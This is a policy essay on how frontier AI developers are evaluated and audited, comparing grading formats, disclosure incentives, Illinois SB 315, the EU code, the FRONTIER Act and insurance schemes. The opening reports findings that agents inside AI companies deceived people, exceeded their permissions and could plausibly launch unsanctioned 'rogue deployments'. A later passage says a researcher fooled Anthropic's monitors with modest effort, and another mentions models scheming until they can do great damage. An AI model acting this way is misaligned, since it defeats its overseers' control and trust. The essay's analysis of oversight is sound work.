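METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is detailed about the risks but often vague about which company they apply to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

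METR relied on the access the companies gave it, benchmarks, open-ended tasks and incidents the companies reported privately. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A customer of one of the four companies can't tell from these findings whether its supplier's monitoring was weak, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate all four may not need to know.

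Buck describes METR's report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. He argues that easy comparisons put pressure on companies to improve, but make them less willing to share private information. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's coarse grades follow the same reasoning, except that METR groups companies together instead of levels of quality.

This arrangement may not be stable. Suppose three companies have monitoring that would each add 100 to their reputations if readers knew about it, and a fourth has monitoring worth 20. If a report groups them together, readers value each at the average, 80. Each of the better three could then gain 20 by publishing the private report METR wrote for it, assuming METR's terms allow this. If all three did, readers would know which company was the weak one. Grouping therefore protects that company only as long as the others don't publish their reports,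 perhaps because they contain secrets.

The strongest companies seem more willing to be named. Anthropic let a METR researcher spend weeks inside the company testing its monitors. The researcher could disable or fool them with modest effort, though monitoring of the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. METR's website lists similar named work at OpenAI, which METR describes as a test of the company's internal agent monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest scores in the AI Safety Index. But Buck's list of assessments also includes a named outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, so named assessments aren't limited to the two top scorers.

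The four companies in METR's report are the top four of the nine in the index. If taking part had nothing to do with a company's score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But the index gives credit for outside testing, and METR may not have approached the other five. Meta's participation fits the theory best, because a middling company with a D+ might have refused a report that ranked it against the others.

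A narrative can also show how a developer responded to criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. A single final grade would not have shown whether Anthropic had started in a good position or reached one only after METR objected.

### How to score a company that won't disclose

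AI Lab Watch lost some credibility at Google DeepMind because it marked Google down for not disclosing information about its security. But scoring companies on a best guess of their security would have rewarded any company that kept quiet about its weaknesses.

The conflict between these two approaches is smaller if the best guess takes account of who is likely to stay silent. Suppose developers' security is spread evenly between 40 and 90 on a 100-point scale, and disclosing it is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points of reputation. An assessor that ignored the silence would give a silent developer 65, and one that assumed the worst would give it 40. Developers above 60 would disclose and the rest wouldn't, so the best guess for a silent developer would be the average of that group, 50.

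If half of all developers, whatever their quality, can't disclose, for instance because the details would help attackers, the right score for not disclosing rises to about 61. Such reasons are common in security, so a very low mark for Google was probably unfair as an estimate of its security, though a low mark for openness would have been easier to defend.

The AI Safety Index partly separates disclosure from safety practices. "Information sharing" is one of its six areas, so companies lose marks there for secrecy, and they can easily fill gaps by answering the index's survey. Silence still affects the other grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− for their safety frameworks although neither had published one, and the Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. DeepSeek had no published framework either and received an F. These grades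 would be easier to interpret if the institute marked which ones rested on evidence about the company and which on its silence.

### A thorough assessment is not a safe model

All these formats grade different things, and their names don't always make that obvious.

| Format | Who grades | Can the company decline? | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, with an auditor the company chooses | Yes | One AI agent |
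| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Accredited certification bodies | Yes | How the company manages AI |
| "Critical" threshold | The developer | It writes its own framework | A model's hacking ability |
| AILuminate grade | MLCommons | Not easily, for public systems | Answers to hazardous requests |
| Maturity rating | SaferAI | No | Preparedness for risks |
| AI Safety Index grade | Seven outside experts | No | The company's safety practices |
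| Frontier Risk Report | METR | Yes | Risks from AI used inside four companies |

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly examines a particular system. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

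Hardly any audit could have earned more than level 1 when the scale was published, so the scale can't yet distinguish much between evaluators. METR's later access to internal models and private records at four companies looks closer to level 2. If such access becomes common, the levels will become more informative.

An audit's level describes how rigorous the audit was, but a reader could mistake level 2 for a better safety grade than level 1. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. A shallow audit detects 40% of dangerous models, a deep one detects 90%, and neither raises false alarms. A model that passes the shallow audit has a 6% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1% for one that passes the deep audit. A model that fails the deep audit is certainly dangerous, yet its developer could still truthfully advertise that it had undergone the more rigorous audit. A reader who knows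 the level but not the verdict learns almost nothing about the model, except perhaps that its developer was willing to have it examined.

The opposite mistake is to treat a clean result as strong evidence without asking how thoroughly the evaluator looked for problems. A report should therefore give the verdict and the level of assurance separately, for example "no serious problem found, level 1".

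An evaluation should also state when its conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. A three-year certificate is reasonable for a management system, which changes slowly. It would be far too long for a model, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy task and its successor solved it in every completed run.

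### Which format suits which reader

A certificate suits a business that needs to exclude suppliers without basic controls, especially when many suppliers are small and wouldn't pay for a detailed public assessment. The business has to check that the certificate covers the product it is buying. A certificate is a poor choice for judging frontier models, because there are only a few developers and readers mostly need to know how those developers differ.

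A relative grade such as AILuminate's is suitable for choosing a safer chat system for ordinary use, but not for judging rare catastrophic risks, because the safest of several models may still be too dangerous to release.

A threshold works well for release decisions if the cut-off is measurable and someone other than the developer tests the model against it. Officials who choose the safeguards also need the number of test runs, the test conditions and the results with safeguards switched on.

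Letter grades for companies are most useful to investors, job applicants and journalists, who can put pressure on the worst performers without the companies' cooperation. Grades work best for practices that leave public evidence, such as published frameworks and whistleblower policies. Someone with inside access should instead write a narrative report on how well a company monitors its own agents. If the evaluator can publish only an anonymous version, it should give the regulator the names, because a regulator can't order a company to fix its monitoring without knowing which company it is.

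## Laws and proposals that change who hires the evaluator

A regulator can require a company to be evaluated but let it choose and pay the evaluator. Most rules written for frontier AI so far do this. They differ more in who can read the findings and whether anyone checks the evaluator's work.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor the developer picks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo outside audits starting in 2028. California and New York have similar laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

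The developer hires an auditor each year and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. This rules out the contingent fees that inflate ratings in Bolton and colleagues' model, but the auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. The act also sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client, which even Gujarat's old pollution audits had. And it doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor that also sold the developer advice, or used its models for free, would have one.

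The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which requires the developer to follow a safety framework it wrote itself. A developer that has promised to "monitor internal agents appropriately" will pass more easily than one that has promised to review 5% of those agents' sessions every week. A developer can also be fined for breaking its framework, so the act gives it a reason to make its promises vague.

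Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow. So readers will usually know that something is missing, which helps to restore unraveling. But the act entitles state officials to see only the redacted report, so they can't easily check whether a deleted passage contained a secret.

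Access could be a problem too. The auditor can see all "materials" it reasonably needs, but the act doesn't mention interviews with staff. The act protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among the recipients. Employees may well notice that omission after the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers.

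No public body licenses or inspects the auditors. The act calls for auditors to be competent and to follow accepted auditing standards, but its penalties apply to developers. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### A European code and a White House agreement

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and they choose the evaluators themselves. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. If it does, it must explain why to the AI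 Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

That explanation is useful because the AI Office can ask whether the search was serious, whereas an ordinary reader can't tell a shortage of evaluators from a reluctance to hire one. The office also receives the evaluators' available reports, while the public gets at most a summary. The AI Act itself lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A developer that hires a lenient evaluator therefore runs some risk that an evaluator it didn't choose will examine the same model.

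The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. None of these layers involves publishing anything. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

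Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is right. OpenAI, for example, counts even the work Goodfire does for OpenAI's own researchers as assessment. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, also objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

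### Licensed verifiers in Connecticut, California and Congress

Other proposals keep private evaluators but require them to get a government licence or approval. Supporters call these evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Connecticut enacted a law of this kind on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The state's consumer protection department will run the scheme as a pilot (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it, as Weil explains in AI Frontiers. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have gone further by letting certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over harm.

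A larger legal reward for certification gives a developer less reason to take precautions on its own. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the developer's expected damages by $5 million. Without a certificate, the developer takes it. If a certificate halves the developer's liability, the precaution still saves $2.5 million and is worth taking. If the certificate removes liability entirely, the precaution saves nothing, so the developer will take it only if the certifier requires it. Weil makes this objection to SB 813, and Connecticut's weaker reward largely avoids it.

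The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two tiers. Large developers would have to hire an annual compliance auditor on almost the same terms as in Illinois, but with explicit access to staff and systems. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, not only whether the developer kept its promises, and its review would include models used only inside the company.

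The bill addresses two problems that the pilots at OpenAI left open. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get a finding removed before officials saw it. The report would also have to describe any important limit on the IVO's access. The bill is less clear about what officials would see from compliance audits. One clause gives them only the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of whatever it redacts.

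The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified lacked adequate precautions. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, which the developer then failed to carry out. This is close to Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, because a verifier that finds nothing wrong keeps its income unless it missed something. If careless work saves an IVO $4 million a year and its licence is worth $50 million, the government has to catch it in at least 8% of years to make carelessness unprofitable. Accidents alone are unlikely to expose that many failures, so officials would need to run their own tests. The rule could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of.

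The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027. The bill would override state laws that impose new auditing and transparency duties, according to BillTrack50, so Illinois's audits might never begin if it passed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who selects and pays | Who gets the findings | Who checks the evaluator |
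|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Developer | Public and state, with redactions | Nobody |
| EU code | In force for signatories | Developer selects; the code doesn't fix who pays | AI Office; the public at most gets a summary | AI Office, indirectly |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Developer | Board committee | Nobody outside the company |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | Company, from up to five approved IVOs | Courts, if the company relies on its certificate | State consumer protection department |
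| California SB 813 | Failed | Developer | Courts, if the developer claimed the shield | An organisation accredited by the attorney general sets the standards |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | Bill | Developer | Public, with redactions; government | No licence required |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Bill | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Government and developer at the same time | Commerce Department |

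### Are licensed private verifiers a good idea?

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that governments understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers can hire experts and revise their methods quickly, and that competition should reward the best of them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. The argument about speed is strong, because a test of hacking ability can become too easy within months, and a verifier can replace it much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

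The objection is that developers would choose and pay these verifiers, so competition could reward leniency instead. Weil adds in AI Frontiers that keeping verifiers honest requires a public body that can question their technical judgments and resist powerful companies, and that a government with such a body would need private verifiers much less.

This dilemma seems overstated. Re-examining a sample of assessments takes far fewer experts than doing them all, and the engineering colleges in Gujarat improved auditors' honesty by re-measuring only a fifth of their readings. A government can also attract people who understand frontier models, as the UK AI Security Institute has done. But the supporters' case depends on building such a body, so private verification is less of a substitute for public expertise than it may sound.

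The threat to revoke a licence is also weaker when few IVOs can assess the largest developers. If only two can, revoking one licence would leave some developers with no verifier, or all of them with the same one, so officials would hesitate to do it. Licensing ten IVOs would make the threat more believable, but it would also give developers more verifiers to shop among. If the government assigned the IVO, it could license many without giving developers a wider choice.

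### Who else could hire the evaluator?

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Main incentive left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy with assigned evaluators | Public body | Developers, by law | Little reward for careful work |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers or donors | A contributor can leave |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Little reason to study extreme risks |
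| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Political preferences |
| Oversight board for auditors | Developer | Developer | Desire to be rehired |

If a public body assigned evaluators and paid them from a compulsory levy on developers, a developer couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator or punish a harsh one by withholding fees. In the earlier model, an evaluator with five equal clients does better by refusing a favour only if the chance of exposure is at least 20%. Under this arrangement, it wouldn't lose any fees by refusing, so even a small chance of exposure would be enough.

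Illinois's SB 315 already requires each large developer to pay its share of what the state spends on administering the act, and a future amendment could add the cost of audits to that charge.

But a levy that pays fixed fees doesn't reward careful work, so the scheme would still need re-testing like that used in Gujarat. Evaluators might also hope for jobs at the developers they assess. Developers would probably ask for the right to reject an assigned evaluator, for example because of its ties to a competitor. If a developer could strike one name from a list of four without giving a reason, it would strike the strictest, and the other three would soon become more lenient to avoid being struck next. Requiring developers to publish their reasons would limit this.

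In a voluntary pooled fund, developers pay into a common pot that the fund's managers spend on evaluators. This gives evaluators limited protection, because a developer can still leave after a harsh report. Suppose five developers contribute equally and the fund shares its money among four evaluators. If one developer leaves, every evaluator loses 20% of its income from the fund. That is a much smaller loss than an evaluator with only one client would face, but the same as one with five equal clients would. The three evaluators uninvolved in the report also lose money, so they have a reason to urge the fourth to be tactful. Each developer would also prefer the others to pay. A fund that donors also supported would be less exposed to a single departure, but donors' preferences could influence it instead.

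### Weil's case for insurers

Weil argues in AI Frontiers that the evaluator should work for someone who loses money if the evaluation is wrong. Under Weil's proposal, the law would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer pays for the harm they cause to others. The insurer would lose money if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much, so it would want accurate evaluations. It could also keep monitoring the developer throughout the policy and make cover depend on safety fixes. Weil models the proposal on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate car safety.

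Insurance has to be compulsory for this to work. A developer with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than that, however much harm it does, so it has little reason to buy cover for larger claims. Compulsory insurance would put an insurer's money at risk for at least part of the harm above that amount. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which takes less knowledge of AI than judging models does.

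Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the fair premiums are $20 million and $10 million. An insurer that mistakes a careless developer for a careful one loses $10 million a year on average, so a rigorous evaluation could easily be worth $3 million to it. The careful developer would also pay $10 million a year less in premiums, which gives developers a financial reason to be careful even when their customers don't care about the people who might get hurt.

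Insurers could revive unraveling too. They charge more when they can't assess a risk, and Weil calls this surcharge a tax on opacity. Developers with good evidence would want to show it to insurers, and developers that stayed silent would pay more. But the evidence might reach only the insurer, so Weil wants the law to require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones.

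Developers could still shop around for insurance. Suppose a developer's true expected cost is $20 million and five insurers make honest estimates with a standard deviation of $5 million. The lowest estimate will be about $14 million on average, for the same reason that the best of several ratings is usually too good. Experienced insurers add a margin to allow for this, but they learn how much to add from past claims, and rare AI accidents will produce few of those. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much data, by charging conservatively. Those cases show that a market can start without good data, but its early prices may still be inaccurate.

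Weil accepts that the proposal fails for the most extreme losses, where an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no group of private insurers could pay that much. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but if the policy pays at most $20 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $2 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $800 million to society and $1 million to the insurer, so the insurer wouldn't pay $3 million for an evaluation of whether the developer had taken it.

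Weil suggests several ways to fill the gap. All frontier developers could share liability for a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. This would also give each developer a reason to care about the others' precautions. Courts could award extra damages after near misses, and the government could share very large losses. The existing American scheme for terrorism losses covers up to $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the COVID-19 estimate, although Congress could set a higher limit for AI.

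Weil also argues that many precautions, including better security, stronger containment during tests, and closer monitoring of agents, reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. This is plausible for the Hugging Face attack, where containment failed. It is less convincing for scheming, because a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do enormous damage would lead to no insurance claims before then. Insurance therefore seems a good way to fund evaluations for fairly common harms, but a levy or public money would still have to fund tests for the rarest ones.

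### Government testing and a board that inspects auditors

Government testers need no fees from developers and don't compete for clients. American officials have been doing more testing, and in May 2026 they signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But participation was voluntary, so the testers still depended on developers for access. Governments also have political reasons to prefer some results to others.

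*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had also decided to share its framework for vetting new models only with a select group of companies. There may be good reasons to hide particular test questions, but the results in Lizzeri's model depend on buyers knowing the disclosure rule. If the public doesn't know what the government tests for or what would count as a failure, people learn very little from hearing that a model has been through the process.

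An oversight board would let developers choose and pay their auditors but would inspect the auditors' work. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after Enron collapsed. It inspects and can punish the firms that audit public companies, and its money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on the companies audited.

Such a board would deter favours by making them more likely to be exposed. If it re-examined 30% of AI audits and recognised a softened report 70% of the time, the chance of exposure would be 21%, just enough to deter an auditor with five equal clients. There are so few leading developers that the board could instead re-examine every audit, which is one of the few ways their small number makes oversight easier. The chance of exposure would then be 70%, enough to deter favours even for a client that provided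 more than half of an auditor's income.

Like accounting inspectors, who rely heavily on an auditor's working papers, the board would need records to inspect. But both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act let a developer restrict note-taking and copying during a compliance audit. The auditor could keep full records at the developer's office, but this would help only if the law gave inspectors access to them. Even then, a board is better at finding conclusions the evidence doesn't support than at noticing tests the auditor never ran.

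### What changes when evaluation is compulsory

When testing is voluntary, readers can learn something from a developer's decision to undergo it. Once the law requires every large developer to have an audit, readers learn almost nothing from the fact that a developer had one, and any useful information has to come from the report. A developer can still send a signal by hiring an auditor known to be strict or by redacting very little. Openly refusing an audit would look worse than before because it would break the law, but a developer with something serious to hide might still prefer to pay a $1 million fine.

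A mandate also weakens the case for coarse grades. If the law made every seller in the earlier example take the test, exact reports would leave readers with no error, and a pass mark would discard information without bringing in any more sellers. But sellers that would have avoided the test would have to pay for it. Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers, which is a good reason for thresholds based on revenue.

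Illinois requires the auditor to give more than a pass or fail by saying whether the developer has substantially complied, describing any material deviations, and assessing the developer's internal controls in detail. This resembles the scheme that works best for maintenance work in Saeedi and Shourideh's model, and it can work in Illinois because developers can't decline the audit.

A mandate also gives evaluators legal support when they ask for documents, so a developer can't end all access after a harsh report. The developer can still hire a different evaluator the following year, and is more tempted to do so because compulsory audits guarantee demand even for auditors that nobody trusts.

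Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year. In a voluntary market, developers hire it because readers believe its reports, so it would earn nothing after a scandal. Under a mandate, some developers need only a signature that satisfies the law, and they might still pay the auditor $3 million a year after a scandal. The scandal would then cost it $2 million a year instead of $5 million, so a much smaller favour would be enough to tempt it.

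A licence that officials are willing to revoke would restore the full $5 million loss. Illinois has made audits compulsory but does not license auditors, so they will have a guaranteed market and less to fear from a bad reputation. The state could fix this before 2028 by licensing auditors, or by re-examining their work and publishing how often they missed something.
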